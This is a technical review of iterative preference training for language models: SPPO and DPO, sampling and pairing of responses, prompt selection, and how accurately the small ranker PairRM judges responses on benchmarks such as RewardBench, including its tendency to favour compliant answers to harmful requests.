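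SPPO could also train on B, C and D, since each has its own target, but Wu and colleagues trained only on the top and bottom responses, A and E, to keep the comparison with iterative DPO fair. They used the middle three only as opponents for estimating the win rates. Leaving those three out of the estimates made little difference for Mistral-7B, whose final length-controlled win rate was 28.26%, against 28.53% with all five.

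SPPO also keeps a separate target for each response. DPO has no such targets, so its loss can improve while both responses lose probability, as in the earlier example where the log-probability of the chosen response fell by 1 nat and that of the rejected one by 11. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that the lost probability must go to responses outside the pair, which no ranker has evaluated. In the matching version of SPPO, with η = 10 and A counted as certain to beat E, the targets are +5 for A and −5 for E. The same changes in log-probability raise SPPO's loss from 50 to 72, so training would discourage them.

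At η = 1,000 this protection is much weaker. With the targets in the table, the same outcome lowers SPPO's loss from 168,400 to about 163,000. The targets are so distant that any fall in E's probability reduces the loss, even if A's probability falls a little too. SPPO still pushes A's probability up at full strength, whereas DPO's push on A has weakened by almost half at that point because the gap between the two responses has grown.

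Many of the targets are impossible to reach. If the policy gives a 400-token response a typical probability of 70% per token, the response's log-probability is about −143, and it can rise by at most 143 nats because no probability can exceed one. As long as the actual changes are small compared with the targets, minimising the squared loss is roughly equivalent to pushing each response's probability up or down in proportion to its win rate minus one half. Wu and colleagues likewise describe SPPO as a "semi-online" variant of policy gradient, the family of reinforcement learning methods that includes PPO. It is only semi-online because the policy generates all its responses at the start of a round and doesn't refresh them as it changes.

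Replacing log Z with η/2 is also a poor approximation when η is large. At η = 1, the five win rates give a log Z of 0.52, close to one half. At η = 1,000, they give 798, while SPPO uses 500. With the exact value, the update would raise only A's probability, by a factor of five, and would lower B's log-probability by 178 nats even though B has a win rate of 62%. So in the experiments, a win rate of one half is a sensible dividing line between responses to encourage and responses to discourage, but η/2 is a poor estimate of log Z. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the right constant could lie anywhere between η/2 and η, depending on how consistent the preferences are, and suggest tuning it.

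Their convergence proof has a similar gap. It covers the average of all the policies over many rounds, with a step size η that shrinks as the number of rounds grows, but the experiments used three rounds and a very large η, and kept the last policy.

SPPO still raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 over three rounds, from 17.11% to 28.53% for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and from 22.92% to 38.77% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Wu and colleagues' own iterative DPO run on Mistral, with the same prompts and ranker, ended with a lower win rate than SPPO. The theory explains less of that difference than the paper's title suggests. A simpler explanation is that SPPO pushes harder on clear wins than on near-ties and never stops pushing up the probability of the chosen response.

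### How many responses to sample

Sampling more responses improves the best one, but with quickly diminishing returns. If the scores of a policy's responses to a prompt follow a bell curve, the best of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 16 is 1.77 above, and the best of 200 is 2.75 above.

The number of model runs needed to rank responses depends on the ranker. A reward model that scores responses one at a time needs 200 runs for 200 responses. PairRM needs 39,800 runs to compare every pair of those responses in both orders, but only 20 runs for five responses. A pairwise ranker therefore suits small samples, unless the developer settles for a method that makes fewer comparisons, such as the bubble pass.

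Sampling more responses per prompt can also make the trained policy worse. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) sampled between 5 and 200 responses to each UltraFeedback prompt, scored them with the reward model ArmoRM, and used DPO to train on the best and worst. They tried this on two versions each of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. Llama-3-8B-Instruct got steadily worse with more samples. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 improved slightly and then declined, and neither of the other two improved consistently.

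Pairing the best of 200 responses with the worst teaches the policy little, because the two are easy to tell apart. The worst response is an extreme case, perhaps garbled or in the wrong language, that the policy would rarely write. Xiao and colleagues' training curves fit this explanation. Best-versus-worst pairs gave the lowest training loss of the six kinds of pairs they plotted, but they did not produce the best policy.

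One remedy is to take the chosen response from all n samples and the rejected one from a random five. With this method, performance improved as n grew, up to a point, and the same happened with a second reward model. For a developer who can generate 50 samples per prompt, this requires nothing extra and seems clearly better than using the worst of all 50 as the rejected response.

A fixed number of samples also wastes computation on prompts where every response is about equally good. *BEACON* (Wan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) decides when to stop separately for each prompt. It scores three sampled responses and uses the scores to estimate the mean and spread of the policy's scores on that prompt. From these it calculates how much one more sample is expected to improve on the best score so far, and it stops sampling if that improvement is below a set threshold. Sampling therefore ends early when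 the first three scores are nearly identical and continues when they are widely spread.

Wan and colleagues tested this in seven rounds of iterative DPO with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, measuring accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. Accuracy was comparable to using a fixed 16 samples per prompt, and the average number of samples fell from round to round as the policy became more consistent. They call the experiment preliminary. Mathematics is also an easier setting than open-ended chat, since its answers are right or wrong. BEACON wouldn't work with PairRM as it stands, because it needs scores that stay fixed as new samples arrive, and a PairRM score changes with the opponent. The stopping rule is also designed only to find a good response, not a useful bad one to pair with it.

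### Which two responses to pair

The usual choice is to pair the best response with the worst, but many other pairings are possible. Xiao and colleagues sampled 200 responses per prompt and marked seven points on the range of scores: the minimum, the maximum, the mean, and one and two standard deviations either side of the mean. These points make 21 possible pairs, and the researchers trained a separate policy on each kind of pair for each of four models, 84 policies in total.

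In most cases, the best pair combined a chosen response two standard deviations above the mean with a rejected response two below it. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this gave a length-controlled win rate of 48.18%, about 3 points higher than pairing the best response with the worst. Keeping the same chosen response but using a rejected response one standard deviation above the mean cut the win rate to 34.63%. No kind of pair made a policy worse than it was before DPO.

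These results were for 200 samples and are no reason to abandon best-versus-worst with five. On a bell curve, the worst of five is on average only 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, so it is seldom extreme. Xiao and colleagues use the worst of five to approximate the point two standard deviations below the mean. The approximation is loose, since the worst sample falls that far on average only when there are about 30, but their experiments suggest that it works.

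*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) argues that the quality of the chosen response matters most. In a simple case, with β = 1 and rejected responses drawn from the reference model, the best possible DPO policy reproduces the distribution of the chosen responses, so it can't be better than they are. The paper also cites earlier work in which pairing the best response with a random other one did about as well as pairing it with the worst. This is compatible with Xiao and colleagues' results if the rejected response only has to be clearly worse than the chosen one without being an extreme outlier, which is usually true of a random response among five.

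Other methods try to find the pairs that would teach the policy most. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) multiplies the quality gap between two responses by sigmoid(−m), where m estimates how strongly the policy already favours the better one. A pair with a quality gap of 3 and m = 2 scores 3 × 0.12 = 0.36. A pair with a gap of only 1.5 and m = 0 scores 1.5 × 0.50 = 0.75, so the method ranks the second pair higher. This is attractive because DPO learns most from pairs that the policy has in the wrong order.

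The best test of such selection found little advantage over random choice. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 7 billion parameters with online DPO, in which the policy writes new responses throughout training. One version picked prompts on which the policy was uncertain, then pairs of responses with a large gap in the policy's implicit reward. The other picked pairs at random. The two had similar win rates under several judges, including one built on DeBERTa-v3-large, the encoder in PairRM, and others from the GPT-5 family. The first version's selection took about 20 times as long per update as random selection.

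Selecting pairs did help in one respect. When Oh and colleagues trained Gemma-2B for harmlessness, some of the runs with random pairs collapsed, and average accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by about 10 points. With selected pairs, it barely changed. They tested only one selection method, which relied on the policy's own probabilities. They didn't compare random pairs with pairs of a ranker's best and worst responses, so their result isn't evidence against Snorkel AI's choice.

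Selecting pairs carefully before labeling them makes more sense when labels are expensive. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) proposes generating a large pool of responses and paying for labels only on the most informative pairs. A 0.4-billion-parameter ranker uses so little compute that the developer can compare all ten pairs and choose afterwards.

### Which prompts to use

Snorkel AI and Wu and colleagues divided the UltraFeedback prompts into three parts and used one per round. Wu and colleagues did this to avoid overfitting, but they report no run that reuses prompts, so the benefit is an assumption. It is plausible because a policy that has already trained on a prompt will tend to write responses like the one it learned to prefer, and five similar responses give the ranker few differences to judge.

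There is little direct evidence. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) compared ways of building pairs for a model that writes sonnets. It scored the sonnets with chrF, which measures the overlap of short character sequences with a reference text. Training on 65 pairs from new prompts raised the score by 0.28 points, and training on 97 pairs from prompts the model had already seen raised it by 0.19, a difference too small to mean much. Making 325 pairs from the same 65 new prompts did not improve the score, which suggests that adding more pairs per prompt doesn't make up for having few prompts.

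There is better evidence on which prompts to include. In *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization* (October 2025), Xiao, Kim and colleagues sorted the UltraFeedback prompts by difficulty. They sampled ten responses to each prompt, scored them with a Skywork reward model, and treated a low average score as a sign of a hard prompt. They then ran one round of best-versus-worst DPO, with five samples per prompt, on either the hardest quarter of the prompts or an equal number from the rest.

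| Policy | Before training | Hardest quarter | Same number of easier prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT | 18.10% | 24.23% | 29.53% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 17.63% | 25.96% | 28.62% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.75% | 34.31% | 34.76% |

The figures are length-controlled win rates, and those for easier prompts are averages of three runs. Hard prompts helped the first two models less and made almost no difference to the third, which started out strongest. Dropping the hardest quarter of the full set slightly improved the first two models. Training on only the easiest 30% improved them more. Tulu reached 38.89%, compared with 34.37% using all the prompts, and Mistral reached 31.43%, compared with 29.24%. Training on a random 30% gave worse results than the full set for both models.

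The team concludes that the policy's capacity is the limit. They tested whether the chosen responses were the problem, since a weak policy may write five bad answers to a hard prompt, leaving even the chosen one poor. Taking the chosen response from 20 samples, or from the much larger Llama-3-70B-Instruct, improved on ordinary training by no more than a few hundredths of a point, and one of the runs with the larger model's answers fell to 26.08%. Working through the prompts from easy to hard didn't help either.

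I am cautious about the 30% figure, or at least its size, for two reasons. First, Xiao and colleagues chose 30% as the best fraction using scores on AlpacaEval 2.0, then reported the gain on the same benchmark. On Arena-Hard, a separate set of difficult questions, the gains over the full dataset were smaller, at 1.3 points for Tulu and 1.9 for Mistral. Second, the measure of difficulty may be unreliable, because a reward model's scores for different prompts aren't strictly comparable. A prompt's average might be low because the reward model underrates the kind of answer the prompt calls for, such as a very short one. However, GPT-4o's difficulty ratings put more than 85% of a sample of 800 prompts in the same quarter as the reward model's scores did.

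Developers who use PairRM can't copy the method directly. PairRM only compares responses with one another, so the average win rate of any five responses to a prompt is about one half, whether the prompt is easy or hard. Developers would need a second reward model to sort the prompts. They would also have to sample responses to every prompt before discarding most of the prompts, which would offset some of the training time saved.

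### Whether GPT-4 supervised the training

Wu and colleagues claim that SPPO achieves its results without additional supervision, such as responses or preferences, from GPT-4 or other stronger models. Snorkel AI claims only that it used no responses from external language models.

The claim about responses is correct for both, since each policy trained only on text that it or its predecessor had generated. Wu and colleagues contrast this with Direct Nash Optimization, a method from the same period whose developers added GPT-4 answers to the training data and used GPT-4 to score the responses.

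The claim about preferences is true only of the training loop itself, since LLM-Blender's *PairRM* (2023) lists UltraFeedback, which includes GPT-4's ratings, among the ranker's training datasets. The four answers to each prompt make six pairs, so PairRM could learn up to six of GPT-4's preferences per prompt. Snorkel AI and Wu and colleagues then used PairRM to rank new answers to prompts from the same collection. If GPT-4 had preferred a long, numbered answer to the question about the wine stain, PairRM may well have picked an answer like that from Mistral's five, and DPO or SPPO would have trained Mistral to write that way.

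"Additional" may be meant to exclude whatever PairRM already contributes. If so, the claim is accurate, but a reader could easily think that the preferences came from people. Some did, but the most relevant examples in PairRM's training data for these prompts were GPT-4's.

The overlap probably also makes PairRM look more reliable than it would be elsewhere. Lin and colleagues distinguish between data with unfamiliar prompts and data with unfamiliar responses. In these recipes, PairRM ranked new responses to prompts it had mostly seen before. A company that runs the same recipe on its own customers' questions changes both the prompts and the responses, and should expect a less accurate ranking. Wu and colleagues also used PairRM to choose their training settings, based on held-out UltraFeedback prompts that PairRM had probably seen before, even though the policy had not.

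UltraFeedback also takes some of its prompts from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. Wu and colleagues used TruthfulQA as one of their benchmarks. Unless those prompts were removed from the training data, a gain on that test is weak evidence of greater truthfulness.

Training two copies of PairRM, one with UltraFeedback and one without, and running the same recipe with each could show how much GPT-4's ratings contributed. Most of the compute would go to the two runs, because training the ranker takes little. Neither Snorkel AI nor Wu and colleagues report such a comparison, so the contribution of the ratings is still unknown.

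## How well PairRM agrees with human judgements

LLM-Blender describes PairRM as approaching GPT-4 in its agreement with human preferences. The paper measured PairRM's *pairwise accuracy* on each of three collections of response pairs that people had already judged. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs on which the ranker picks the same winner as the human judges.

*Prometheus 2* (Kim, Suk and colleagues, 2024) uses the same collections and lists their sizes. The Auto-J set, named after a 13-billion-parameter judge model, has 58 prompts and 1,392 pairs. MT-Bench has 80 prompts, and people compared 3,360 pairs of answers to them. HHH Alignment has 221 prompts with one pair each, sorted into helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness and "other".

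| Test | Pairs | Ties allowed | Random guessing | PairRM | UltraRM-13B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-J | 1,392 | Yes | about 33% | 59.05% | 59.85% | 61.9% |
| MT-Bench human votes | 3,360 | Yes | 34.26% | 59.00% | 56.00% | 63.87% |
| HHH Alignment | 221 | No | 50% | 84.62% | 83.71% | 88.69% |

UltraRM-13B is a reward model about 30 times the size of PairRM. Its small lead over PairRM on the Auto-J benchmark is probably a copying error, because LLM-Blender lists 59.85% as both UltraRM's overall score and its score on one of the eight categories. Weighting the category scores by category sizes of 72 to 288 pairs reproduces the overall scores of PairRM, GPT-4 and the Auto-J model. The same weighting gives UltraRM 58.98%, or 821 correct pairs, compared with 822 for PairRM.

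GPT-4 got 40 more pairs right than PairRM on Auto-J. It was furthest ahead on code, with 69.2% against 58.3%, while PairRM was slightly ahead on exam questions. On HHH, GPT-4 got 196 of 221 pairs right and PairRM got 187, a gap that could easily be luck. The gap of nearly five points on MT-Bench is less likely to be luck, though the 3,360 pairs come from only 80 prompts and so provide less evidence than 3,360 independent pairs would.

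### Ties and the level of chance

A score of 59% on Auto-J or MT-Bench is well above chance. The human judges could prefer either response or call a tie, so picking one of the three options at random is right a third of the time. LLM-Blender reports 34.26% for random guessing on MT-Bench, which is about what a single random run over 3,360 pairs would give.

Ties also lower the best possible score for a ranker that never predicts one. PairRM outputs a continuous number that is almost never exactly zero, and LLM-Blender doesn't explain whether or how it converted these numbers into ties. Suppose people call 20% of the pairs a tie. A ranker that always picks a winner can't score above 80%, and a coin flip scores 40%. A ranker that is right on 75% of the remaining pairs scores 60% overall. PairRM's 59% could therefore reflect much higher accuracy on the pairs where people had a clear preference.

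Kim and colleagues' comparison of PairRM with Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 is misleading because it treats ties inconsistently. They reprint PairRM's 59.00% and 59.05% in columns for accuracy without ties, where Mistral scores 63.82% and 60.94%. This makes Mistral look like the better judge of responses, and Snorkel AI's choice of PairRM to train that model look like a mistake. But LLM-Blender lists the 59.00% beside a chance level of 34.26%, which makes sense only if ties count, since chance would be 50% without them. With ties counted, Mistral scores 53.81% and 53.88%, about five points below PairRM. PairRM also leads on HHH, which has no ties, by 84.62% to 67.42%.

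### How often people agree with one another

No ranker can match every human verdict, because people disagree. In a study cited in Wolfe's *Using LLMs for Evaluation*, GPT-4 agreed with human preferences 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. That figure is for pairs with a clear winner. Agreement is lower when ties are counted, because two people can lean towards the same response and still disagree about whether the difference is large enough to pick a winner.

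In *MindTailor* (2026), which tests chatbots for emotional support, model judges agreed with human experts on 77% of comparisons when ties were excluded and 69% when they were included, slightly below the level of agreement between people. PairRM's 59% agreement on MT-Bench should likewise be compared with a ceiling well under 80%.

Other preference data has an even lower ceiling. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) puts the ceiling at 60% to 70% for Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and OpenAI's summary comparisons, because the annotators often disagreed. PairRM scores 64.8% on the helpfulness data and 71.2% on the summaries, so it has little room to improve on either.

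A ranker can agree with people more often than they agree with each other, even if its judgement is no better than a person's. Suppose that for every pair of responses, 80% of people prefer response A. Two people picked at random both choose A 64% of the time and both choose B 4% of the time, so they agree on 68% of pairs. A ranker that always picks A agrees with a random person 80% of the time, because it always matches the majority view, while each person sometimes departs from it.

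Comparing the ranker with a majority verdict also raises its agreement score, because a majority is less erratic than a single vote. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), recent language models used as judges agreed with the majority on 71.5% to 84.2% of summary pairs. Those figures aren't comparable with PairRM's 59% on MT-Bench, because the tasks, the treatment of ties and the number of people behind each verdict differ.

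### RewardBench

Lambert and colleagues built RewardBench, a test with less room for disagreement. It pairs a chosen response with a rejected one that is worse for a reason someone can check, such as a bug or a wrong fact. Every pair has a winner, so random guessing scores 50%. The chosen response is about as long as the rejected one or shorter, so a model can't score well just by favouring long answers.

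They tested more than 80 models, including PairRM-hf, the version of PairRM for the Hugging Face software library. The comparison uses a January 2024 version of GPT-4.

| Category | Pairs | PairRM | GPT-4 (January 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | 90.2% | 95.3% |
| Chat Hard | 456 | 52.2% | 74.3% |
| Safety | 740 | 40.1% | 87.2% |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | 49.0% | 86.9% |
| Prior Sets | about 17,200 | 69.6% | 70.9% |
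| Overall score | | 59.2 | 84.3 |

PairRM does well on the Chat category, which mostly pairs a strong model's answer with a much weaker one's. The Prior Sets category consists of older preference datasets and counts half as much as the other categories in the overall score. An earlier version of *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (2024) attributes the lower weight to noise and a lack of clearly defined tasks.

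Chat Hard contains 319 adversarial pairs in which the worse response looks good. In many of them, the rejected response is a fluent answer to a slightly different prompt. If the user asked how to clean a cast-iron pan, for example, the rejected response might explain how to clean a steel one. PairRM picked the right response in 136 of the 319 pairs, or 43%. It did worst on 92 pairs whose rejected response answered a similar prompt written by GPT-4, scoring 31.5%, which is too far below 50% to be chance. PairRM probably prefers the more polished response and gives too little weight to whether it answers the question. GPT-4 scored 70.7% on the same pairs but only 56.7% on another adversarial subset, where PairRM scored 42.5%.

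**Safety** tests whether a model prefers a refusal when the request is harmful and an answer when the request only sounds harmful, such as a question about how to kill a computer process.

| Safety subset | Better response | Pairs | PairRM's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests | Refusal | 100 | 9% |
| Offensive requests | Refusal | 100 | 1% |
| XSTest, harmful prompts | Refusal | 154 | 36.4% |
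| XSTest, harmless prompts | Answer | 250 | 95.2% |
| Do Not Answer | Refusal | 136 | 36.0% |

PairRM almost always prefers the response that complies. In the first two subsets, it chose the refusal in only 10 of 200 pairs. The published average of 40.1% is somewhat too low. Weighting the subsets by the sizes listed in the paper gives 47.7%, and the published averages for PairRM and several other models can be reproduced only by swapping the two XSTest sizes. Neither average shows how strongly PairRM prefers compliance. A developer who uses PairRM to train a policy on harmful prompts can expect the "chosen" response to be the one that complies.

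PairRM scored 84.48% on HHH's harmlessness questions despite this problem, so a high score there doesn't show that a ranker will prefer refusals to harmful answers.

**Reasoning** has two parts, mathematics and code, which count equally. PairRM's score of 49.0%, close to chance, is the average of about 65% on code and 33.3% on mathematics. Each code pair contains a correct program and one with a bug, which often differ by only one or two tokens, so 65% is respectable for a general-purpose ranker. In mathematics, the correct solution is a reference answer written by a person, and the wrong one comes from a language model. PairRM chose the wrong solution twice as often as the right one, possibly because it favours model-written text. Lambert and colleagues warn that differences in format could bias the results in this category. The 33.3% therefore doesn't measure mathematical ability alone,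 but it is still a good reason not to use PairRM to choose between solutions to a mathematics problem.

RewardBench also allows a rough check on PairRM's design, because it includes OpenAssistant's reward-model-deberta-v3-large-v2, which uses the same encoder but scores each response separately. That model scored 22.8% on Chat Hard, against PairRM's 52.2%, which fits LLM-Blender's argument that reading both responses together helps with subtle differences. The two models' training also differs, so the design may not explain the whole gap. On Safety, the OpenAssistant model did much better than PairRM, scoring 75.1%. It preferred the refusal for 82% of the dangerous requests and 99% of the offensive ones. An encoder of this size can therefore learn to favour refusals, so PairRM's failure to do so must come largely from its training.

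### Overlap between training and test data

PairRM nearly matches GPT-4 on Prior Sets, the only category where its training data gave it an advantage. Lambert and colleagues warn that PairRM and UltraRM-13B were trained on the training splits of several datasets in this category: Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, OpenAI's summary comparisons, and Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), which draws on Reddit votes. LLM-Blender's list of PairRM's training data includes the first two but not SHP.

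A training split has different questions from the test set, but the same kinds of prompts and responses, judged by the same kinds of people under the same instructions. A model trained on thousands of these examples can learn what those annotators liked, which may not carry over to other people or tasks.

| Test set | In PairRM's listed training data | PairRM | UltraRM-13B | GPT-4 (January 2024) |
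|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI summaries | Yes | 71.2% | 69.4% | 66.5% |
| Anthropic helpfulness | Yes | 64.8% | 66.9% | 60.1% |
| SHP | No | 58.7% | 75.8% | 67.1% |
| HHH Alignment | No | 83.7% | 79.6% | 89.6% |

PairRM beats GPT-4 on the two datasets it trained on but does worse than GPT-4 on SHP and HHH, which it didn't train on. UltraRM, which did train on SHP, beats GPT-4 on that dataset by almost nine points. This pattern is what one would expect if training on a dataset improved a model's results on it, though four datasets are too few to prove that. For a developer whose prompts are unlike those in any of the four datasets, PairRM's results on SHP and HHH are the better guide.

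### The comparison with GPT-4

LLM-Blender's claim that PairRM approaches GPT-4 in agreement with human judgements is fair for the three tests in PairRM's model card. PairRM's improvement over random guessing is 84% of GPT-4's on MT-Bench and about 90% of GPT-4's on HHH and Auto-J. The GPT-4 version used for MT-Bench and HHH is GPT-4-0613, from June 2023, while the one used for Auto-J is listed only as "GPT-4".

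The statement doesn't hold as a general claim about judging responses. On Chat Hard, PairRM's advantage over chance is only 9% of the later GPT-4's, and on Safety and Reasoning it does no better than chance. The three tests in the model card would not have revealed this, because they consist largely of ordinary requests. HHH, the only one with a section on harmlessness, is small and doesn't show PairRM's tendency to rank refusals low.

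Even on MT-Bench, the result depends on the version of GPT-4 and the details of the test. Lambert and colleagues also ran the human votes through their own software, and PairRM scored 65.0%, GPT-3.5 Turbo 69.1%, and GPT-4 from January 2024 72.0%. In LLM-Blender's table, PairRM is ahead of an earlier GPT-3.5 Turbo by 59.00% to 57.12%. The two tests may treat ties differently, so their scores aren't directly comparable, but the change in order suggests that PairRM never ranked very reliably between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4 is also a weak standard by now, since the best models of late 2026 are far stronger.

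### Measurement noise

Small differences between rankers may come from the software. A user of RewardBench's code reported that one reward model's accuracy was 42.9%, 47.6% or 48.0% with a *batch size* (the number of inputs processed at once) of one, two or three, respectively. Batch size should affect only speed.

In Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench*, the developers gave a reward model built on DeBERTa five identical copies of the same text in one batch. The five scores should have been equal, but they ranged from −1.98 to −2.74. A model with a different architecture gave the same score, −1.11, all five times. The developers blamed the way Hugging Face's library handles batches for DeBERTa. Other models' scores also varied, though less, for reasons such as rounding and the way the software cuts or pads the text. On 985 pairs from UltraFeedback,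 one OpenAssistant reward model scored 59.0% with a batch size of 1 and 60.0% with a batch size of 20. The developers concluded that an error of 1 to 3% is unavoidable on most accuracy results.

They didn't test PairRM, which is also built on DeBERTa. Some of the noise may cancel out in its scores, since each is the difference between two numbers from the same run. Developers can check for noise by putting the same comparison into a batch five times. If the scores differ, a batch size of 1 is safer but slower. This noise would matter most for close pairs, and it could also make the results inconsistent when the two responses are swapped.

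An error of 1 to 3% is large enough to explain the one-pair difference between PairRM and UltraRM on Auto-J, and possibly PairRM's gap to GPT-4 there. LLM-Blender reports 84.62% for PairRM on HHH, and Lambert and colleagues report 83.7%, a two-pair difference that an error of this size could also explain.

A model can score responses consistently and still disagree with human judges. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), two language models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, each rated 300 responses three times. Their ratings barely changed between runs but correlated at only 0.34 and 0.28 with those of nine human annotators.

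### Single pairs and whole systems

A ranker that makes many mistakes on single pairs can still identify the better of two systems. Suppose people prefer system X to system Y on 60% of prompts, and a ranker matches their choice on 65% of pairs, with errors that fall at random. The ranker then ranks X higher on 0.60 × 0.65 + 0.40 × 0.35 = 53% of prompts. X's margin over an even split shrinks from ten points to three, but about 1,100 prompts are enough to detect it with reasonable confidence.

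Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested PairRM on summaries of Reddit posts in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*. PairRM and GPT-4-0613 each judged how often summaries from eight systems beat 256 summaries written by people. All eight systems used Pythia, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. Some had only learned to imitate good summaries (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT), while others had also trained with DPO. The systems also differed in temperature, which sets how random the model's choice of words is.

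| System | Win rate according to GPT-4 | Win rate according to PairRM |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, temperature 0.5 | 52.3% | 54.7% |
| DPO, temperature 0 | 50.4% | 55.5% |
| DPO, temperature 0.25 | 46.9% | 51.6% |
| DPO, temperature 0.75 | 40.2% | 40.6% |
| SFT, temperature 0.5 | 37.5% | 38.7% |
| SFT, temperature 0 | 36.7% | 39.8% |
| DPO, temperature 1 | 23.4% | 27.3% |
| SFT, temperature 1 | 22.3% | 23.0% |

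PairRM and GPT-4 ranked the eight systems in the same order in 26 of 28 pairs. In each of the other two pairs, the systems' win rates under GPT-4 differed by less than two percentage points, or five summaries at most. PairRM gave all eight systems slightly higher win rates than GPT-4 did, by 2.7 points on average. Chen and colleagues decided that PairRM was a good enough substitute for GPT-4 and used it for the rest of their summarisation experiments, which saved time and money.

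This was an easy test for PairRM, because it had trained on human judgements of summaries from the same source and the win rates of the best and worst systems were 30 points apart. The reference judge was GPT-4, so the table shows that PairRM can replace GPT-4 on this task but doesn't directly measure its agreement with people. Two judges can also produce similar win rates without agreeing on individual summaries. For example, each could prefer the model's summary on a different half of the posts.

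Averaging removes only random errors. If system X refuses 200 dangerous or offensive requests and system Y complies with them, then judging by its RewardBench results, PairRM would prefer Y about 190 times. Adding more prompts of this kind would make the wrong result look more certain.

Iterative DPO relies on single pairs, which are harder to judge than those in most benchmarks. RewardBench sorts pairs of MT-Bench answers into three groups by the gap between their ratings out of 10. PairRM scored 92.9% on pairs rated 10 and 1, 90.0% on pairs rated 9 and 2–5, and 64.9% on pairs rated 7–8 and 5–6. The last group has only 37 pairs, but it is probably the closest to five answers sampled from the same policy. Taking the best and worst of the five helps because they are further apart than a random two.

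Some of PairRM's remaining errors should cancel out over 20,000 training pairs, much as they do in a win rate. But a bias toward polish over relevance, or toward compliance over refusal, would push the policy in the same direction on every pair it affects. In a live service that uses best-of-n, the errors don't average out for the individual user.

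## Newer small preference models, and what higher accuracy buys

PairRM's low scores on safety come largely from its training data, so a model of about the same size could do much better. Two projects from 2025 produced such models. TinyRM processes both responses together, as PairRM does. The smallest Skywork-Reward-V2 models score each response separately, and their advantage comes from millions of carefully checked preference pairs.

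### TinyRM

*Tiny Reward Models* (Pan, 2025) fine-tunes ModernBERT, a text encoder from 2024, in two sizes of 150 million and 400 million parameters. Encoders of this kind learn language by filling in blanks, and the fine-tuned models, called TinyRM, compare responses the same way. The input consists of an instruction such as "Which response is safer?", the two responses, labelled Choice 0 and Choice 1, and the words "The better option is choice" followed by a blank. The model's preference is given by the probabilities it assigns to the two digits in the blank. The training loss is −log of the probability of the correct digit.

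PairRM puts a new scoring head on top of the encoder. Pan also tried a new classification head, and a version that labelled every token as belonging to a good or a bad response. Both did worse than the fill-in-the-blank format, possibly because the encoder is already good at filling in blanks.

Pan trained separate specialists for chat, reasoning and safety, and one generalist on all the data. Pan froze the lower layers of each model to preserve what the encoder had learned about language in general. For the reasoning specialists, Pan also used DoRA, which trains a small correction to the weights instead of changing all of them.

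| Model | Parameters | Chat | Reasoning | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyRM, three specialists | 400M each | 78.8 | 91.2 | 89.3 | 86.4 |
| TinyRM, three specialists | 150M each | 73.5 | 83.3 | 78.4 | 78.4 |
| TinyRM, one generalist | 400M | 71.0 | 76.7 | 79.2 | 75.6 |
| OpenAssistant's DeBERTa reward model | 400M | 82.8 | 38.5 | 73.4 | 64.9 |
| Llama3-SteerLM-RM | 70B | 89.7 | 90.6 | 92.8 | 91.0 |
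| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | – | 93.0 | 84.7 | 81.6 | 86.4 |

These are accuracies on RewardBench, with its two chat categories merged. On reasoning, a 400-million-parameter encoder appears to match a reward model 175 times its size.

That comparison is uneven because TinyRM sees both responses at once. RewardBench normally has a reward model score each response separately, which makes it harder to catch a small difference between them, such as a one-character bug in a program. Pan admits this, but argues that developers can also show the model both responses in practice. That works for picking the best of five answers, but not for scoring a single response. PairRM is a fairer comparison because it also reads both responses, and it did no better than chance on Reasoning or Safety.

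The overall score of 86.4 also combines the results of three specialists, so a developer would have to identify each prompt's type and send it to the right one to get that accuracy. The generalist is the right model to compare with PairRM, and even the 150-million-parameter specialists beat the generalist. Pan tried to combine the specialists by averaging their weights, but the merged model didn't do well in every domain. Pan chose the learning rate, the number of frozen layers and the wording of the instruction through a search, and describes no separate validation set, so some of the specialists' lead may come from settings that happen to suit RewardBench.

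The Chat column is the least reliable. In RewardBench's own results, OpenAssistant's model got 22.8% on the hard chat pairs, which outnumber the easy ones. If the combined score were weighted by the number of pairs, it couldn't exceed 57%, but the table lists 82.8%. Either the easy pairs carry much more weight or the scores come from a different run. Chat is still the specialists' weakest domain, which Pan attributes to a shortage of good public data. Most of their chat training data came from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset, which PairRM also used. One pass of extra training on ordinary conversations raised the large chat specialist to 83.9%.

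### The smallest Skywork-Reward-V2 models

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) released eight reward models in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, the smallest with 0.6 billion and 1 billion parameters. All are built on chat models (Qwen3 or Llama 3) and trained with the standard Bradley-Terry loss. The new part is the data, which began as 40 million preference pairs, mostly from public datasets whose labels came from language models.

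Human annotators first checked a small part of the data, using search engines and running code where that helped. Language models then labelled more pairs, using the most similar human-checked pairs as examples in the prompt. Liu and colleagues trained a reward model on these pairs, collected more pairs like the ones it got wrong, and repeated the process eight times. For the remaining millions of pairs, they trained a second reward model on the human-checked pairs alone and kept a pair only if its label agreed with that model and with at least one other automatic judge. This left 26 million pairs, of which people had checked fewer than 500,000, at $0.10 to $0.70 each.

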